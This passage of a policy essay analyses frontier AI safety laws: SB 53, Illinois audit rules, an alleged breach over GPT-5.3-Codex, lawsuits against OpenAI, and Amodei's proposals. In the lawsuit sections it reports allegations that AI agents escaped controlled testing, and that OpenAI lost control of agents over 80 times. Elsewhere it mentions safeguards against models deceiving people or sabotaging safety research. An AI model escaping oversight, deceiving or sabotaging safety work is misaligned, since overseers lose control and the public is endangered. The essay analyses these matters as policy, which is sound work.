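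Defenders of these laws can reply that vagueness has other consequences for a company, such as publicity. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind would now have to explain revisions like those they made in 2025. The attorney general can fine a company that publishes no justification, but the law sets no standard for judging one. The rule also doesn't affect frameworks that were vague from the start.

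Comparison also puts pressure on companies. Every framework has to cover the same ten subjects, so readers can see which companies said nothing of substance about, for example, outside assessors. SaferAI's scores reward firm commitments over tentative ones, so they push companies in the opposite direction from the fines. Even so, the highest-scoring company earned only about a third of the available marks in 2025, which suggests that embarrassment alone does not produce ambitious promises.

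### What an auditor would check

Audits could strengthen or weaken companies' incentive to write vague frameworks, depending on what the auditor has to judge. An audit of adherence checks whether a company did what its framework says, while an audit of adequacy checks whether doing so is enough to keep the risk acceptable. If a framework promises one hacking test before each release, an auditor of adherence looks for the test results, and an auditor of adequacy also asks whether that test would have revealed a dangerous model.

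According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, auditors under SB 315 must evaluate whether the company is complying with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are any material gaps. The first two mainly concern adherence to the framework. The third could mean gaps between the framework and what staff do, or gaps in the framework itself. On the second reading, an auditor could report that a promise is too vague to check, and the vagueness would count against the company. Nobody will know which reading auditors prefer until they begin work in 2028.

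Illinois, like California, encourages but does not require companies to match the best disclosures in the industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The statute therefore gives an auditor little basis for calling a framework inadequate.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor can see and how little it must take on trust. No current audit goes beyond the first level, but they recommend that leading developers soon move to the second, which requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. The top two are not yet feasible.

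Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", since companies that choose and pay their own auditors may pick lenient ones. They want common terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a body that audits the auditors. Illinois has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

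Even a narrow audit would help, because an auditor could check promises that outsiders can't. Outsiders noticed when xAI failed to publish the test results it had promised for Grok 4, but they cannot see whether a company has restricted access to its model weights as it promised.

### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that this was the first launch it treated as "High" capability for hacking under its framework, and that it did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

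The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that it required the safeguards only in narrower circumstances. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

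OpenAI's defence shows how an ambiguous framework can protect a company. If a developer may explain what its framework means when it releases a model, it can choose an interpretation that the model satisfies. A regulator could insist on the ordinary meaning of the text, but no fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, so there is no ruling on how strictly to read a framework.

### Lawsuits under older laws

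California's most serious action against an AI developer relies on general law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct that SB 53 punishes.

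The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but also asks the court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, which may be why California sued under older laws. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI had said in October that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its findings.

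The first claim would partly punish OpenAI for misleading assurances, so a company that had said less would be less exposed to it. The second, the nuisance claim, concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing created, and a vague framework is no defence to it. If that claim succeeds, liability will give developers a reason to be careful regardless of what they wrote in their frameworks.

The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53's narrow definition, a developer would not have to report most such cases unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

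Private groups cannot seek fines under SB 53, but four of them, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under unfair competition law on 12 November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

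State officials have also generally relied on broad consumer protection laws in AI cases, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). That may change in 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act, and was still hiring lawyers for it.

### Amodei's proposal to set the level by law

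Some developers now say that publishing and following their own rules is not enough. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026). An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal would tie fines to worldwide revenue and keep state laws in place unless Congress passed a law at least as strict, Quartz (2026) reported.

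Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further. It proposed requiring developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their labs, and letting the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Under this plan, a company could not avoid a duty by wording its framework loosely, because the law would set the waiting period and officials would decide which training runs were too risky.

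In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. In autumn 2026 he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord promising "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Institute for Law & AI describes a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would combine safety rules for the most advanced models with limits on state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could lower the standard in all three states.

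David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Part of the plan is open to this objection. Anthropic already assesses its models' risks and lets outsiders test them, so a duty to do both would mean little extra work for Anthropic and more for a newcomer.

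The objection applies less well to the rest of the plan. The waiting period and the power to block training would first affect the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the few companies likely to have it. Its rivals could catch up while it waited. The effect on smaller companies would depend largely on which companies the plan covered. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties, and Sacks would have a stronger case against a federal law without a similar exemption.
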